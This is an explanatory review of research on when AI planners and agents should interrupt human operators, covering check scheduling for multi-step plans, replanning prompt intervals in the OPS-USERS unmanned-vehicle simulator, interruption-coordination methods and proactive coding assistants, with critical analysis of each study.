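An operator's answer can also help with later tasks. In *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams*, Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev consider a robot that faces a known sequence of tasks and can attempt each one, hand it to a person, or ask the person to demonstrate it. Their simulation assigns a penalty of 10 to an attempt, 100 to a handover and 200 to a demonstration. A robot that considers only the present task will never prefer a demonstration to a handover. But if three similar tasks are coming and one demonstration teaches the robot to do them all, a demonstration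 followed by two attempts totals 200 + 10 + 10 = 220, compared with 300 for three handovers. With only two such tasks, handing both over gives a slightly lower total.

Over 20 simulated tasks of fitting blocks into slots, planning ahead cost less than methods that considered one task at a time. The advantage disappeared when the robot started with eight learned skills, because it could then do most of the tasks itself. Vats and colleagues assume that the person is always available and always succeeds, so the savings they report do not account for unanswered requests, which were a problem for Friday.

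### Checking a plan of many steps

An agent carrying out a sixteen-step plan could ask for a check after any step. If it applied the one-decision rule to each step separately, it would ignore how the checks interact, since a check after step 4 leaves less for a check after step 5 to find.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by watching eight people supervise AI agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same cycle. They checked the result to *confirm* it was right. If it was not, they read the record from the beginning to *diagnose* the first mistake. They then told the agent how to *correct* it and waited while the agent *redid* the work from that point. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job unaided.

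The researchers turned this cycle into a calculation. Suppose the operator has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check will come after step *j*. The expected time needed to finish the plan correctly is then:

*T*[*i*, *j*] = time to confirm step *j*

+ P(steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct) × (best time from *j*)

+ the sum, over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(the first error is at *m*) × (time to diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to correct *m* + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + best time from *m* − 1)

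The "best time" from a step is the smallest value of *T* among all possible places for the next check. After an error at step *m*, the calculation resumes from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right, because the agent may get the repeated steps wrong again. The calculation leaves out the time for the agent's first run through the plan, which is the same wherever the checks are.

Since each value of *T* depends on values for later steps, the method starts at the end of the plan and works backwards. It finds the best time from the second-to-last step, uses that to find the best time from the step before, and so on to the beginning. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time when choosing a schedule, because the operator has to correct every error no matter when it is discovered.

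A two-step plan is small enough to solve by hand. Let confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take 1 unit of time per step, and let each step be right 90% of the time. Once the operator has verified step 1, the only option is to run step 2 and check it. Call the expected time for this *x*. Confirming takes 1, and one time in ten the operator must also diagnose and the agent redo the step, after which they are back where they started:

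*x* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *x*), so *x* = 1.33

Now go back to the beginning. With a single check at the end, there is a 10% chance that step 1 is wrong, which means diagnosing one step, redoing two and starting over. There is a 9% chance that step 1 is right and step 2 wrong, which means diagnosing two steps, redoing one and continuing from step 1. Calling the total *E*:

*E* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *E*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so *E* = 1.88

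With a check after each step, the total *S* is:

*S* = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *S*), so *S* = 2.67

Repeating the calculation for steps that are right only half the time reverses the result:

| Accuracy of each step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

(These totals assume that the operator keeps the same schedule after an error. If the schedule can change at that point, as in Zhou and colleagues' formula, the worse options improve to 2.59 and 8.25 but remain worse.)

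The two schedules are equally good when each step is right about 62% of the time, but this break-even point depends heavily on how long it takes to confirm a step. If confirming takes 2 units instead of 1, the break-even point falls to about 41%, so a single check at the end is better even at 50% accuracy. Confirming takes roughly that long for an operator who has to leave other work for each check and then resume it. Confirmation time should include this resumption lag, but Zhou and colleagues count only the time spent on the check.

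### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played the cooking game Overcooked. The plans had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with assumed accuracies of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step, so only about a third of the plans would be free of errors. Each participant did each kind of task once with checks at the times the model had calculated and once with a single check at the end.

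The calculated checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had less to look through. They spent less time on diagnosis, and the agents had less work to redo.

Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early, but by only about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made the task 4.5% slower, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the agent had little to redo anyway.

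Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. However, they watched a loading screen between checks, so they had little flow to disrupt. An operator supervising three other vehicles might answer differently.

The average saving of 13.54% probably overstates what people would gain over a mix of runs with and without errors. The experimenters decided in advance where errors would occur, and both runs in each compared pair had an error in the same place. The statistics are consistent with 144 such pairs, so the average appears to leave out runs without errors, where extra checks can only add time. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of real runs would have no errors.

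The model also counts only time. Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the total time, and the model gives a second of waiting the same weight as a second of checking. Someone who can do other work during the wait might prefer a slower schedule with fewer interruptions. The model also cannot represent an error that loses money or can't be undone.

It also assumes that every check reveals whether the work so far is right, in effect setting *q* at 100%. In the preliminary observations of eight people, however, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials, sometimes because it wasn't clear what counted as one. For example, an agent had chosen a hotel that cost slightly more than the alternatives but was better placed for transport.

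The researchers tested only one alternative on people, a single check at the end. They compared others by simulation, placing checks at random with different average frequencies. Very few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and very many took up too much time. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than random placement at the best frequency. Most of the benefit seems to come from having about the right number of checks, so a simple rule such as "check every four steps" might do nearly as well.

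### As planners become more accurate

Zhou and colleagues chose their error rates to match agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step benchmark tasks. That figure is out of date because it comes from tests of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are several generations old. In a purchasing test by Wang and colleagues from October 2026, the model gpt-6.1-sol extracted 640 sets of price quotes, made 640 cost calculations and chose 640 suppliers without error. However, the steps were short, and the researchers had written the documents for the test. The model also received exactly the data it needed for each step, which is easier than navigating a website for half an hour.

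Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the error rate. Wang and colleagues ran four scheduling methods on the same purchases, so at most 480 of those 1,920 steps were distinct. If the steps are independent, 480 successes with no failures let us be 95% confident only that the error rate is no higher than about 0.6% per step. At 0.6%, a sixteen-step plan would go wrong nearly 10% of the time, more than twice the 4.2% threshold in the example at the start.

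Zhou and colleagues calculated how the best schedule of checks for a sixteen-step image-editing task changes with the accuracy of each step. When each step is right 70% of the time or less, the operator should check after almost every step. Above 80%, the number of checks falls quickly, and at 99% only the final check remains. If some steps are less reliable than others, the checks cluster around the less reliable steps.

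When errors are rare, the formula leads to a simple approximation:

best number of steps between checks ≈ √(2 × time to confirm / (error rate × (time to diagnose a step + time to redo it)))

In the image-editing simulation, confirming took 10 seconds, diagnosing 3 and redoing 10. With an error rate of 1%, the best gap between confirmations is about 12 steps. This gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so the error rate has to fall to a quarter of its value before the gap doubles. Longer plans can also cancel out the effect of better accuracy. At 99% accuracy per step, a 16-step plan is entirely correct 85% of the time, but a 100-step plan only 37% of the time. People who give an agent longer jobs because it has become more reliable may therefore need intermediate checks again.

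Rare errors can still justify an interruption if they would do enough damage. Suppose a planner is about to delete a database that would take a hundred hours to rebuild. If a 20-second review catches 80% of errors, the planner should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 1 in 14,000. Few planners could estimate their own reliability that precisely. Zhou and colleagues suggest making checks mandatory before high-stakes actions, whatever the planner's estimated accuracy.

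## How often should a planner ask an operator to review a new plan?

A planner may also interrupt because it has found a better plan. The four-vehicle planner can offer an improved schedule about every ten seconds, so it has to withhold most of them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology varied how often it prompted its operators and measured the effects on workload and the mission. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on how often a planner should prompt its operator, but its results are easy to overinterpret.

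### The OPS-USERS simulator

The mission runs in a simulator called OPS-USERS, whose displays have also been used to control small real vehicles in the air and on the ground. At the start, the operator cannot see any targets and does not know how many there are. When a searching vehicle finds one, the operator labels it hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a priority. The vehicles track hostile and unknown targets by returning to them from time to time, and can do other work in between. The longer a target goes unobserved, the less certain its position becomes. Past a certain point, the planner counts it as lost and the vehicles have to search for it again. The armed drone engages hostile targets once the operator approves.

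The operator approves a list of tasks, and the vehicles divide them up by bidding. The vehicles receive a new task only when the operator approves a schedule that includes it. Until then they continue with their current tasks, and a vehicle with spare time can search.

The display for comparing schedules shows the current schedule as a gray shape, the planner's proposal as a green one, and a version the operator can edit as a blue one. Color fills each shape to show how much of the map the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do, so the fullest shape represents the best plan by those measures. If the operator drags in a task that the vehicles lack the time or fuel for, the task pops back out.

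The design is meant to let people compare plans at a glance instead of working through figures. But participants had only one screen, as a soldier with a laptop would. The comparison replaced the map, so they couldn't see the vehicles while reviewing a plan.

### Following the prompts or ignoring them

Each of the 31 participants had about half an hour of training and then ran three ten-minute missions. Prompts came every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third, or about 20, 13 and 5 prompts per mission. The order varied between participants. At each prompt, the green button lit up and a sound played.

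Cummings and colleagues reported in 2010 that rapid replanning could cause high workload and so worsen the whole system's performance. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report that shorter replanning intervals kept participants busy for a significantly larger share of the time. About 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them.

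Only nine participants consistently opened the comparison when the planner prompted them. The other 22 followed some of the prompts or essentially ignored them, and they performed worse. Participants could open the comparison at any time, so those who ignored the prompts did not necessarily review fewer plans. The 2010 analysis describes operators who ignored the planner's timing and replanned rapidly on their own initiative, which increased their workload and limited the vehicles' performance.

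The researchers controlled how often the button flashed, but not how often people reviewed a plan. Participants generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between reviews, and Clare and colleagues suggest boredom may have been the reason. Participants may also have wanted to avoid delays. An operator who has just labeled a target as hostile, or marked a neglected corner of the map for a search, has to approve a new schedule before the vehicles will act on it, so waiting for a prompt could delay them by up to two minutes.

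A person who is quick with the interface might both keep up with the prompts and find more targets, so following the prompts may not itself improve performance. Similarly, patients who take their pills faithfully often do better even when the pills are placebos. The nine played more video games than average, which fits this explanation. They also had no military experience, and participants who did have it tended to have negative attitudes toward unmanned vehicles, which is a concern because the system is designed for soldiers.

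### An operator who accepts everything

The following year, Cummings and colleagues used the same data to measure what a person adds to the planner. They excluded the other 22 participants and compared the nine with one "perfectly obedient" operator, who completed 27 missions, nine at each interval. This operator opened the comparison at every prompt, accepted the proposal (usually responding within half a second) and never created a search task.

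The nine led in targets found by more than 20% at every interval, and by as much as 50%. They also covered up to 30% more of the map when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not reliably more at 120 seconds. They did not destroy more hostile targets or measurably improve tracking, which the planner already did successfully 79% to 99% of the time. Cummings and colleagues attribute the extra targets to people's judgment of where the vehicles should search and when they should return to areas they had already covered.

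This comparison does not isolate the value of reviewing schedules. The nine operators changed about 30% of the planner's proposals, but they could also create search tasks on the map, which the obedient operator never did. Most of the extra targets may have come from those search tasks. If so, the operators needed the schedule comparison mainly to send their own ideas to the vehicles, and a simple "send" button might have worked nearly as well.

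The obedient operator's role required so little judgment that having only one matters less than it otherwise would. The 27 missions are a reasonable measure of what the planner achieves when nobody corrects it, but a poor measure of how real operators who trust it too much would behave. Those operators would respond more slowly and would probably still intervene now and then.

A more serious problem is that Cummings and colleagues chose the nine for this analysis because they had outperformed everyone else. The 50% figure therefore describes what the best third of participants added under the most favorable interval. The average participant presumably added less. Some may even have made the planner's result worse, since the researchers note that operators who refuse to work with the planner can degrade the whole system's performance.

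### Was workload the cause?

The nine operators searched less of the map and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120. Twenty prompts in ten minutes probably didn't overload them, because they were busy only 44% of the time on average. Earlier research, including a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers, had found that performance can drop significantly when people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

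A queue helps to explain why trouble starts well before 100%. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary at random, and the operator does one at a time. If the operator is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, a new job waits on average:

waiting time = typical length of a job × *u* / (1 − *u*)

At 44% utilization, a newly found target waits for about 0.8 times the length of a typical job, compared with 2.3 times at 70% and nine times at 90%. In the formula, the wait rises smoothly through 70%, so that figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. The 44% is an average that may hide short periods of overload, and it excludes time spent watching the map. Still, it is little evidence that the nine operators had too much to do.

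The obedient operator's missions suggest that at least part of the effect of the interval has nothing to do with human attention. This operator had almost nothing to decide, yet the vehicles still covered more of the map as the prompts became less frequent. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because new tracking and engagement tasks wait for the next approved schedule, and the vehicles search in the meantime.

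The statistical evidence that the interval had an effect in this analysis is also weak. The overall tests showed no reliable effect on the area searched or the number of targets found. The difference between 30 and 120 seconds appeared only when the researchers compared pairs of intervals for the nine participants, and for targets found it was barely significant (*p* = 0.046). The 2010 analysis, which included the participants who struggled, provides better evidence that frequent prompts increase workload.

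### What a fixed clock leaves out

Because prompts came at fixed times, the experiment could not show whether a planner does better by choosing which plans to present. The plan available at the next prompt might respond to a newly discovered hostile boat or only offer a slightly shorter route. Cummings and colleagues point out that such planners treat even a 1% gain as an improvement, although people are often content with a plan that is good enough.

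A fixed interval also makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of prompts from the effect of their value. More of the mission changes in 120 seconds than in 30, so a schedule offered after the longer wait probably differs more from the old one and is more worth reading. If operators do better with fewer prompts, this could be because they lose less time or because each prompt is more useful.

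Regular prompts are also easier to prepare for than the irregular ones a working planner would produce. And ten minutes is too short to show how people respond after several hours of a busy mission, or of a quiet one like those discussed later.

Even so, a simple calculation shows why an intermediate interval can be best. Suppose each review loses 8 points' worth of attention to other work. Just after a review, the current plan is as good as the planner can make it. It then falls behind the best available plan at a steadily growing rate, losing 0.01 points per second after one second, 0.02 after two, and so on. If *c* is the loss from a review and *k* is the growth in the rate of loss (here 0.01), the average loss per second with a review every *I* seconds is:

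*c* / *I* + *kI* / 2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is smallest when:

*I* = √(2*c* / *k*)

With these invented numbers, the best interval is 40 seconds:

| Time between reviews | Points lost per minute to reviewing | Points lost per minute to an outdated plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| 30 seconds | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 40 seconds | 12 | 12 | 24 |
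| 45 seconds | 10.7 | 13.5 | 24.2 |
| 120 seconds | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The total hardly changes between 30 and 45 seconds, so an experiment would need many participants to tell those intervals apart. If the operator is busy and a review takes four times as much away from other work, the best interval doubles from 40 to 80 seconds. If the mission changes so fast that plans become outdated four times as quickly, the best interval halves to 20 seconds. A planner with one fixed interval would therefore ask for reviews too often in some missions and too rarely in others.

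In practice, plans become outdated at an uneven rate. A schedule may stay nearly optimal for a minute and then become badly outdated when a drone finds a new target. Suppose that only five of the sixty schedules in a ten-minute mission follow from events like that. A planner that showed only those five would interrupt no more often than one that prompts every 120 seconds, but its prompts would arrive when the operator could benefit from reviewing a new schedule. This experiment did not include such a planner.

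### Later experiments on the same simulator

Clare and colleagues ran a follow-up with 29 people and 15-minute missions. Prompts again started at intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but participants could now change the interval with a dial. Participants found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, in missions that started with a 30-second interval. They destroyed the most hostile targets when the starting interval was 45 seconds.

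This result supports the earlier finding that frequent prompts do harm, but it makes the cause harder to identify. On average, participants opened the schedule comparison about equally often and were about equally busy whatever the starting interval, so the number of reviews cannot easily explain why they did worse after starting at 30 seconds. Perhaps the flashes and sounds distracted them even when they did not respond. The missions also used different scenarios, which may account for some of the difference, although the researchers describe them as similar in difficulty. Sixteen of the participants had used the simulator in an earlier experiment, so the follow-up did not test an entirely new group.

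In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings also let operators adjust the prompts. They found that more replanning went with more destroyed targets but worse tracking, so no single rate is best for both. A commander might accept frequent reviews when the main goal is to destroy hostile targets, but they would be a mistake in a surveillance mission, where the main failure is losing a target.

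*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) reports operator workload at two prompt intervals in a busier mission. Thirty-one operators each ran two ten-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and one with prompts every 45. Compared with a calmer mission on the same simulator, there were twice as many targets, the vehicles moved five times as fast, and operators received 71% more chat messages. Average utilization, the measure of workload, was above 70% for almost the entire mission with 30-second prompts, but only briefly at the beginning with 45-second prompts. Mission performance did not differ significantly between the two intervals.

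The figures make it possible to estimate how much time these operators had for reviews. Work other than scheduling, such as labeling targets and answering messages, kept them busy for roughly 45% of the mission. To stay below 70%, they could spend at most 25% of their time comparing schedules and creating search tasks. That is 7.5 seconds per prompt at the 30-second interval and about 11 seconds at the 45-second one. If they had tried to review every schedule the planner could produce, one every ten seconds, they would have had 2.5 seconds for each. As a rough rule:

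shortest sustainable interval = scheduling time per prompt / (0.70 − share of time taken by other work)

If each prompt leads to 10 seconds of scheduling work, the operator can handle one every 40 seconds in the busy mission. In the calmer mission, other work took between 10% and 30% of the operator's time. If it took 20%, the operator could handle a prompt every 20 seconds. This rule gives only the minimum interval between prompts, because a review may not be worthwhile even when the operator has time for it.

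Clare argues that the extra work at 30 seconds brought no gain because overloaded operators intervene less effectively, which cancels the benefit of intervening more often. His computer simulation of operators reproduced the result this way. However, he had built the harmful effect of overload into the simulation and fitted some of its other settings to the same missions, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. Another possible explanation is that schedules produced 30 seconds apart differ too little for the additional reviews to matter.

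### Beyond four vehicles

Clare also reanalyzed an experiment in which pairs of operators supervised 24 simulated robots looking for victims inside a building. The robots searched autonomously, but an operator could take over and steer one by hand. Operators who did this least found the fewest victims, while those who did it most found no more than those in the middle and reported greater time pressure. Operators chose how often to step in, so differences in skill could explain part of this pattern. Still, the pattern resembles the result from the busy four-vehicle mission, where extra interventions took effort but brought no measurable improvement.

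With more vehicles, several events are also more likely to need explaining at the same time. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people recruited online rated their workload while monitoring several drones. The median ratings were 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two scenarios with multiple events. Displaying each event with the drones' response helped participants tell the different actions apart. How long a review takes therefore depends partly on how the planner presents the information, and a clearer display could make more frequent prompts tolerable.

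The largest trials involve far more machines than anyone could review one at a time. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023) in a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In these studies, one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Ordinary practice is much more cautious. US civil rules require a waiver before one person may fly more than one small drone at a time.

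*GURU* argues that the aircraft should handle rapid coordination while a person sets the mission's aims and limits, authorizes certain actions and deals with exceptions. This would greatly reduce the number of plans a person must approve. But the software would have to recognize exceptions, including kinds its designers had not foreseen.

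## Who should choose the moment of interruption?

A designer could let the operator choose when to deal with a prompt, or have software estimate when the operator is free, instead of setting the interval between prompts in advance.

### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents watch for news that could affect its mission. With *immediate* interruption, an agent interrupts as soon as it has news, and the operator must stop steering to deal with it. With *negotiated* interruption, the agent announces that it has news, and the operator decides when to look, or whether to look at all. With *mediated* interruption, an intermediary program holds the news and decides when to interrupt. With *scheduled* interruption, news arrives only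 at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

The flashing green button in the four-vehicle mission combines two of these methods. The prompts are scheduled, but the review is negotiated because the operator can press the button late or ignore it.

To compare the methods, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. In each round of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped, and each had to bounce three times to reach safety. The player also had to solve 80 small matching puzzles per round. The game kept running behind each puzzle, which hid it much as the schedule comparison hid the map from the four-vehicle operators.

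In the immediate version, each puzzle appeared right away. In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced it, and players pressed a key when they were ready. They could also go back to the game with puzzles still waiting. In the mediated version, a program counted the diplomats on the screen and held puzzles back until there were few diplomats or too many puzzles were waiting. The scheduled version switched to the puzzles every 25 seconds.

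Players saved the most diplomats with the negotiated version and the fewest with the scheduled one, even though they found both kinds of interruption easy to predict. On average, about seven puzzles built up in 25 seconds, and players had to finish them all before the game came back, so the long absences probably explain why they saved so few with the scheduled version. Players finished the puzzles soonest with the immediate version but got more of them wrong. They solved puzzles later with the negotiated version and left more of them undone. McFarlane therefore recommends negotiation, or immediate interruption when small delays are critical.

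The experiment found no evidence that the mediated version saved more diplomats than the immediate one. The mediated version used a crude measure of workload, because the number of diplomats in the air is a poor guide to whether one is about to hit the ground. A planner that counted an operator's open tasks could make the same mistake, since four quiet vehicles may need less attention than one that is about to lose its target.

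No method suited everyone. Seventeen of the 36 players liked the negotiated version best, but nine ranked it third or last. Before the experiment, players rated their own experience and skill at handling interruptions, but these ratings did not predict how well they did. Players did tend to do better in the game with the methods they ranked higher afterward, though perhaps they liked those versions because they had done well in them. Even so, operators will probably choose better settings after some practice with each than before it.

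### Giving the operator a dial

In the follow-up experiment by Clare and colleagues, operators could use a dial on the map display to set the time between replan prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or to switch the prompts off. The researchers added the dial because at least a third of the operators in the fixed-interval experiment had ignored the prompts. Each of the 29 participants ran three missions, one for each starting interval, for a total of 87.

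Participants used the dial in 54 missions, or 62%. Most of them did not move far from where they started:

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of the average interval | Mean of the average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 102 seconds |

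(The averages weight each setting by how long it was in force. They leave out ten missions in which the operator switched the prompts off at some point.)

Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, meaning that the starting value shaped what operators considered reasonable. Some of it may be inertia, because operators who never touched the dial stayed at the starting value. Those who did turn it tended to lengthen the short intervals and shorten the long one. Nine operators used the dial in only one of their three missions, and seven of them did so when prompts started at 120 seconds, so they seem to have minded long gaps more than frequent prompts.

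Workload was similar across missions, both in the share of time that operators were busy and in their own ratings. With fixed intervals, more frequent prompts had kept operators busier, so Clare and colleagues attribute the change to the dial. That is plausible, but nobody flew these missions without a dial for comparison. In 12 of the 29 missions that started at 30 seconds, the operator never used the dial and so got the same prompts as in the fixed-interval experiment. Operators could also limit their workload by ignoring the button.

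### Why did the starting interval matter?

Operators found fewer targets in missions that started with a 30-second replanning interval, although they reviewed plans about as often and were about as busy as in the other missions. In their report on the dial, Maere and colleagues likewise say that operators favored particular intervals regardless of the starting setting.

Operators may have reviewed plans at different moments even though the averages were equal. Those who started at 30 seconds all reviewed plans at a similar, rapid pace, while those who started at 120 seconds varied twice as much, some reviewing rapidly and others seldom. People prompted often may have reviewed plans when the button flashed, while people prompted rarely may have done so when something happened on the map. If so, two operators could open the comparison equally often, but one at more useful moments.

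However, Clare and colleagues found no correlation between the average interval between prompts and any measure of performance. If frequent prompts did the harm, operators who spent more of a mission at longer intervals should have done better. The harm might still have come from the first few minutes, before operators had adjusted the dial. With only 77 usable missions, the researchers could also have missed a weak relationship.

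A more mundane explanation is that the missions themselves differed. Clare and colleagues varied the order in which participants experienced the three starting intervals, which guards against practice effects, but they do not report rotating the three scenarios among the intervals. If every mission that started at 30 seconds used the same scenario, nobody could separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of that scenario's targets.

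The vehicles searched about the same share of the map in all three conditions but found fewer targets in the 30-second one. This makes it more likely that the targets in one scenario were harder to find, but it doesn't prove it, because vehicles can cover the same area in a better or worse order. Repeating the experiment with every scenario paired with every starting interval could settle the question. Until then, the claim that a fast start harms performance rests more on the fixed-interval experiment than on this one.

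### Software that judges whether a person is free

An operator with a dial has to give some attention to setting it. A mediating program would remove that burden if it could detect when the operator was free.

In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) tested such a program on a mobile robot. Forty-two people built wooden structures, with breaks in between, while the robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structure. It stopped at a distance and used its camera to check the person's gaze, posture and nearby objects, such as a phone or a book. For some participants, the robot approached once the software had classed them as interruptible for 2.5 continuous seconds. For others, it approached after a random wait or when a hidden person watching the camera feed gave the signal.

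| | Random wait | Software | Hidden human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests made during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Average wait before asking, if the person was building | 17 seconds | 46 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Median delay before the person began to help | 48 seconds | 21 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Median rating for timing and consideration, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

People responded sooner to better-timed requests, although the difference between the software and the random wait could be chance (*p* = 0.08). But the robot had waited longer before making those requests. Its wait and the person's response time add up to roughly 65 seconds for the random wait, 67 for the software and 188 for the hidden human. (These totals are only a rough guide because they mix averages with medians.) Banerjee and colleagues do not count the first wait as wasted, because a robot could use it to look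 for someone else to ask, but a planner with a single operator and an escaping target does not have that option.

Better timing did not help people complete more tasks, either, partly because those with the random robot ignored some of its requests. The two people who took turns as the hidden human also disagreed about good moments to interrupt, despite having the same instructions. One never interrupted a build, while the other sometimes sent the robot in as a build was ending.

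A free moment can also be valuable to the person who has it. In *Efficient Human-Robot Interaction for Robust Autonomy in Task Execution*, a short report on 28 people, Banerjee and Chernova (2018) found that participants considered the better-timed robot more considerate but reported a higher workload. The likely reason is that its requests used up their breaks. A planner that fills every quiet minute with a schedule comparison could tire its operator in the same way, even if it never interrupts a task.

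Some systems use measurements of the body to decide when to interrupt. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions while sensors recorded their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and software tracked hesitant mouse movements. When the estimated mental load passed a threshold, a window offered an explanation from a language model. The system adjusted the threshold after each question, for example lowering it after an unaided wrong answer so that help would come sooner next time. Each participant also used a version that reversed these adjustments and one that made them at random.

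People accepted 68% of the offers with the proper adjustments, 44% with random ones and 39% with reversed ones. They answered 62%, 55% and 51% of the questions correctly, respectively, so accuracy was 7 to 11 points higher with the proper adjustments. The 21-point improvement that Liu and colleagues emphasize is relative to an opening block of questions used to calibrate the system. Some of the 7-to-11-point difference may reflect the amount of help rather than its timing, because people accepted help on about ten of the 20 questions with the proper adjustments and on six or seven with the other versions.

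All three versions used the same sensors, so the experiment does not show that measuring skin conductance is useful. The adjustments also relied on immediate feedback about whether each answer was right. A planner could rarely get such quick feedback about whether its operator had made a good decision.

### Unrequested help for programmers

Programming assistants use simpler signals, such as a pause in typing or the completion of a step. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 students wrote small programs with three versions of an assistant, two that offered help unasked and one that waited for a request. The students took up 53% of the 398 unrequested offers and ignored 35%. The other 12% disrupted their work. Students took up 73% of the offers that followed a change of several lines, such as pasting in a block of code, and 67% of those that followed running the program.

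The assistant also treated 30 seconds without typing or cursor movement as a sign of low workload, which worked badly because the students were often thinking hard about a problem. A planner that monitored only clicks would make the same mistake with an operator who was silently tracking four vehicles.

Students rated the two versions that offered help 3.8 and 4.6 out of 7 for disruption, compared with 1.6 for the version that waited. They took about the same time to finish their programs with each version.

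Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed professional programmers at their ordinary work for five days. An AI assistant made 229 offers to improve their code. The programmers opened 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, when a programmer records a finished set of changes. Of the offers that came just after they had rejected an AI edit, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. One programmer said an offer at that point felt "like advertisement".

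However, the assistant also offered different help at each moment. After a commit, it offered to review completed work, and after a rejected edit, it offered more of what the programmer had just refused. Kuo and colleagues also found that programmers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code they had not requested, compared with 101 seconds for code they had. But the unrequested help more often came as a change they could apply directly, while the requested help included more examples they had to adapt.

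A third experiment, *Need Help?* (2024), shows that an assistant can raise output and still annoy people. Sixty-five students wrote programs with an ordinary chat assistant and with one of three versions that made suggestions without being asked. With suggestions, their programs passed 12% to 18% more tests. Two versions left at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and 90% and 80% of their users preferred them to the ordinary chat. The third waited 5 seconds, and only 47% of its users preferred it, although they still passed about 12% more tests. That version also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, so students may have disliked the number of suggestions as well as their timing. The gain in output is also hard to attribute to unrequested help, because only the versions that made suggestions could see the student's code.

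Users outside programming have similar complaints. Four of the ten players who tried a game assistant in *Oops, Not Now* (2026) disliked its interruptions, but they seldom objected to its advice. *FocusBuddy* (2026), which tested reminders for healthy desk work, describes a participant who ignored two prompts while working on a hard problem and acted on a third that came just after they solved it. Writers interviewed for *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) judged timing by whether the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment.

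The two student experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Newer models should make more offers worth opening, but they can still offer good advice at a bad time. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) reports that language models still tend to speak too early in group conversations.

Across these experiments, people were more willing to accept well-timed offers and thought better of the systems that made them. There is less evidence that good timing improves people's work, and most of it comes from Liu and colleagues' quiz. If well-timed replan prompts lead an operator to open more comparisons, the operator may still not choose better plans.

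### Dividing the choice between planner and operator

A planner can let the operator choose the moment for as long as waiting is safe, then interrupt. Suppose a target will escape in 60 seconds, and the operator needs 15 seconds to redirect a vehicle. The planner can show a quiet signal immediately and let the operator choose when to respond during the first 45 seconds. If the operator hasn't responded shortly before the 45 seconds are up, the planner can cover the screen with an alarm. A prompt about a slightly better schedule has no such deadline, so it can wait until the operator is ready, or disappear when a newer schedule replaces the one it proposes.

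The planner can also time the quiet signal better without cameras or skin sensors, because it already has a record of when the operator labels a target, answers a message or approves a launch. These actions are the closest equivalents in the four-vehicle mission to a programmer's commit, and a signal just after one of them is less likely to interrupt a task. But the operator may be about to start something else, so the signal should still be easy to postpone.

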